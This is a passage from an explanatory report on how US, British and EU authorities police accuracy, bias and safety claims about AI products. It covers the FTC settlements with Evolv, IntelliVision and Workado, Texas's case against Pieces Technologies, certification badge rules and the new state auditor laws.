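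The rule has less effect on vague claims. The FTC generally ignores "puffery", exaggeration that no reasonable customer takes literally, so a claim like "the smartest inbox in medicine" is legally safer than one that states a percentage.

### Four cases

Since 2024, American authorities have settled at least four cases over claims about how well an AI product performs. The FTC brought the first three in the table and the Texas attorney general brought the fourth:

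| Company and product | Claim | What the authority alleged | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv, weapons scanners | Detects all weapons and ignores harmless items | Scanners missed weapons; the false alarm rate reached 50 per cent at a higher sensitivity | No unsupported claims; some schools could cancel contracts |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition | Zero gender or racial bias; trained on millions of faces | No adequate evidence on bias; images of about 100,000 people | No claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing |
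| Workado, detection of AI-written text | 98 per cent accurate | 53 per cent on general text | No accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence; notice to customers |
| Pieces Technologies, summaries of hospital records | Severe errors in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries | The figure was probably inaccurate | Define each advertised metric and explain how it was calculated |

None of the four companies paid a fine. Because they all settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

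#### Evolv's independent test

Evolv sells walk-through scanners used at schools and stadiums. It promised that they would find weapons without making visitors empty their pockets. The FTC said a scanner reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife used to stab a student in October 2022. When officials then raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate rose to 50 per cent.

Evolv also advertised a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation from "a trusted, fully independent third party". Ferguson (2024) writes in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that Evolv allegedly did not disclose that it had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences.

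The centre had produced two versions of the report. According to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*, Evolv released a 25-page version in which its scanner did relatively well. A 52-page version, which the university mistakenly gave to the technology firm IPVM, showed that the scanner found only 58 per cent of knives and missed two very small handguns on two attempts. Even if every statement in the shorter version was accurate, it could mislead schools by leaving out how many knives the scanner missed.

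Evolv disagreed with the allegations and said the FTC had challenged only how it described its products in old marketing, not their "core efficacy". This is partly right, since the order lets Evolv make any claim it can support. But the complaint also criticized the products themselves, alleging that scanners had missed weapons in schools.

The order appears in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), and a judge signed it on 5 December 2024. It covers claims about "testing, or the results of any testing". The evidence for these claims must come from qualified people who worked objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. A report the vendor helped edit would have trouble meeting that standard.

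#### Why schools got no refund

Schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel them within 60 days of receiving a notice. The order excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or ordered and deployed additional scanners more than 45 days after first using them. These schools had more opportunity to find the problems, but some had probably also spent the most.

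FTC commissioners disagreed even about this remedy. In 2021 the Supreme Court had ruled that the agency could not get money back for customers under Section 13(b) of its statute, which it used against Evolv. Holyoak argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) that cancelling future payments rewrote the contracts and amounted to a refund. Ferguson replied that the remedy only stopped Evolv from continuing to profit from a deception, though he placed it "on the very edge" of the agency's authority.

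Ferguson's argument is better for customers, but it does little about money already spent. Suppose a school signed a four-year, $200,000 contract in January 2023, with equal yearly payments, and cancelled after two years. It would save $100,000 but get back none of the $100,000 it had paid.

#### IntelliVision and the meaning of "bias"

IntelliVision supplied facial recognition for home security systems. The FTC alleged that the company had no adequate evidence for its claim of zero gender or racial bias, and that many of the "millions of faces" it claimed were computer-made variants of pictures of the same people. Public testing made such claims easier to check, and Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reported that NIST's test results undermined them.

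Bias has no single agreed definition. Suppose the software fails to recognise 2 per cent of both male and female residents, but mistakes a male stranger for a resident once in 10,000 attempts and a female stranger once in 2,000. It is unbiased by the first measure, but its error rate on the second is five times higher for women. In a separate statement on this case, Ferguson wrote that a company that doesn't say which definition it means must be able to support every reasonable one. This makes "zero bias" a risky claim and gives companies a reason to advertise the narrower result they have.

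The FTC approved the final order 5–0. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025) dates the approval to mid-January 2025. FTC orders of this type normally last 20 years. When the FTC announced the case, the maximum penalty for breaking such an order was $51,744 per violation.

#### Workado's 98 per cent

Workado claimed that its detector was over 98 per cent accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT, according to the Federal Register (2025). The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only to classify academic writing. Independent testing found the detector 53 per cent accurate on general text, close to the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

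Even a true score of 98 per cent on academic papers would not have supported the advertisement, because Workado offered the tool to people checking other kinds of writing. The FTC's order required Workado to retract its claims and notify its customers, according to CyberScoop. The FTC finalised the order on 28 August 2025 (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*).

#### Pieces and the very small number

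Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' conditions for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often the AI makes something up) of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement and said the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its error rate accurately.

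A figure this low is very hard to prove. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find none. At five minutes per summary, that is 25,000 hours of work. Software could do some of the checking, but then somebody would have to measure how many errors the software misses.

The five-year settlement requires Pieces to explain what any metric in its advertising means and how it was calculated, and to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. For benchmark claims, requiring these explanations is a better remedy than a general ban on unsupported statements, because a hospital that can read the definition of "severe" can judge the figure for itself.

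### What the FTC still enforces

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review all its orders and seek changes to those that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the agency found that the facts alleged in its complaint did not amount to a violation.

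The decision poses little threat to the three orders above. The FTC had objected to what Rytr's customers might do with its tool, whereas Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado had made claims about their own products. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* concludes that the agency has shifted its focus to false claims that companies make about their own products. The agency also approved Workado's order a month after the Action Plan appeared. In September 2026, the FTC's *Evolv Technologies* case page showed no change to the Evolv order.

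According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency's newest policy proposal deals with developers who alter a model's answers because of state law, while earlier FTC work mostly dealt with claims about what AI can do.

But the FTC is still interested in safety claims. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each demand more than 50 pages long, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. It asked for marketing materials and records of safety incidents, and planned to send demands to outside AI organisations later. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, had already reported that the investigation included METR. The demands are not accusations, but they could give the FTC both a company's safety claims and the evidence the company had when it made them.

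### British and European rules on badges

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) also requires advertisers to hold evidence for objective claims before publishing them. Its code treats anyone likely to see an advertisement as a consumer, including people buying for a business, so a British clinic could complain about Sorrel's sales page. The ASA can publish its ruling and tell the maker to withdraw the claim, but it cannot impose a fine.

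British consumer law bans traders outright from displaying a quality mark without authorisation or falsely claiming that a public body has approved a product. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. These bans do not cover a badge that a company has earned from an undemanding certifier.

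The European Union has gone further for one type of badge. A directive adopted in 2024, which member states had to apply from 27 September 2026, bans any sustainability label that has neither a public authority nor a qualifying certification scheme behind it. To qualify, a private scheme must meet these conditions:

- Its requirements are public, and its owner consulted experts and affected groups when developing them.
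- Any company that can meet the requirements may join on fair terms.
- The scheme has a procedure for suspending or withdrawing the label.
- A third party checks compliance, and is competent and independent of both the company and the scheme's owner.

If the EU applied these conditions to AI badges, AIUC-1 would probably have to change. Its requirements are public and outsiders contribute to them, but AIUC both owns the scheme and runs the technical tests. ISO/IEC 42001 would come much closer to meeting the conditions, because its auditors do not work for the bodies that wrote the standard.

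The rule would be a useful model because a regulator could remove a badge by pointing to a missing procedure, without proving that the product is bad. It would not stop all weak certification, because a scheme can meet every condition and still set an easy pass mark, and companies can still pay their certifiers. The directive also covers only marketing to consumers and only environmental and social characteristics. A badge promising equal treatment of ethnic groups might count as social, but one for accuracy or security would not.

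### Rules for the people who check

The FTC can already act against certifiers that lie about their own work. In 2014 it charged TRUSTe with failing to carry out more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The lawsuit that names Delve may show whether companies involved in certification can also be held liable for losses suffered by their customers' users.

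New laws try to deal with the problem earlier. They can require a company to get an audit, set qualifications for auditors, or require somebody to publish the results. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the main state laws of 2026, most of which address only one or two of these:

| Measure | Who has to be audited | Who may do the checking |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Nobody | Independent verification organisations (IVOs) that show the state their expertise, independence and documented methods; designation by 2028 |
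| California, AB 1405 | Nobody | AI auditors, who must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | A pilot assesses AI systems against risk standards set by the state | Up to five IVOs that the state selects |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced AI, every year from 2028, for catastrophic risks | Independent, qualified professionals |

California is creating qualified verifiers without requiring anyone to use them, while Illinois will require audits of a few very large companies. Neither helps a clinic buying Sorrel very much, because Sorrel's maker can ignore the Californian scheme and is far too small for the Illinois law to cover.

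Designation could still be useful if large buyers insisted on it. But Kalkar and colleagues note that many of these measures acknowledge the lack of agreed standards for judging AI tools or the verifiers. A state can easily check whether a verifier has written down its methods, but will find it much harder to judge whether they work.

Requiring an audit doesn't guarantee that buyers will see the results. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, in force since 2023, tries to ensure that they do by requiring a public summary of the results as well as an independent bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, since some may not have used such tools, and employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers a tool. That discretion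 is a serious weakness, because outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is hiding its results.

#### The White House accord

Technology leaders signed an AI accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes it as self-regulatory. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

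The companies will therefore hire their auditors before they know what standards their controls must meet. A company and its auditor could still agree on a provisional scope, and the auditor needs time to learn how the company works. But "independently audited under the White House accord" would mean very little in January 2027 unless the company named the requirements and published the findings.

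The accord is voluntary, so missing the deadline does not by itself break any law. But if a company had told customers that it would hire an auditor, the FTC could treat the broken promise as deceptive. The FTC's chair, now Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's AI task force, as Curi notes. This may help the agency notice a broken promise, but it also means he would be enforcing a programme he helps to run.

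### Late cases, business buyers and official badges

Enforcement usually comes after customers have relied on the claim. Evolv released its short report in 2022, and the FTC announced the settlement in November 2024, more than two years after the first contracts it covered. By then Evolv had sold scanners to hundreds of schools. Penalties for a second offence deter only companies that have already been caught. If the worst likely outcome for a first offence is an order to stop, a company can profit from an exaggerated claim for years and keep most of the money.

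Business buyers also get less protection than consumers. The FTC sometimes acts for them. In August 2026, it announced that Cox Media Group and two other firms would pay $930,000 over false claims about an AI-powered marketing service (FTC, 2026). But customers cannot themselves sue under the FTC Act. Texas law lets many buyers sue over deceptive practices, but not businesses with assets of $25 million or more, a limit that would exclude many private hospitals.

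Lawmakers have some reason to expect large companies to look after themselves, and Evolv says it always encouraged customers to test its products. A small clinic cannot do that, but it can put the advertised claim in the contract, and a maker that believes the claim should be willing to agree. For example, Sorrel's maker could promise that the current version will flag at least 90 per cent of urgent messages in an annual test by an agreed laboratory. If it fell short, the clinic could cancel and get back that year's fee, a refund the FTC could not get for Evolv's schools, without having to prove deception.

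Official recognition of certifiers creates a further risk, because government approval is attractive in advertising. According to Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims*, Evolv claimed that the British government had tested and approved its technology, but the BBC reported that this was untrue. A company whose verifier is designated by California could truthfully advertise its product as "verified by a state-designated organisation". Customers could easily take this to mean that California had approved the product, although the state would have examined only the verifier.

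States could prevent much of this by attaching conditions to a designation. They could require any advertisement that mentions the state to name the exact product and version, give the date and result, and link to the full finding. If a client broke the rule, the verifier would have to withdraw its finding or risk losing its own designation. This would give the verifier a financial reason to read its clients' advertisements.
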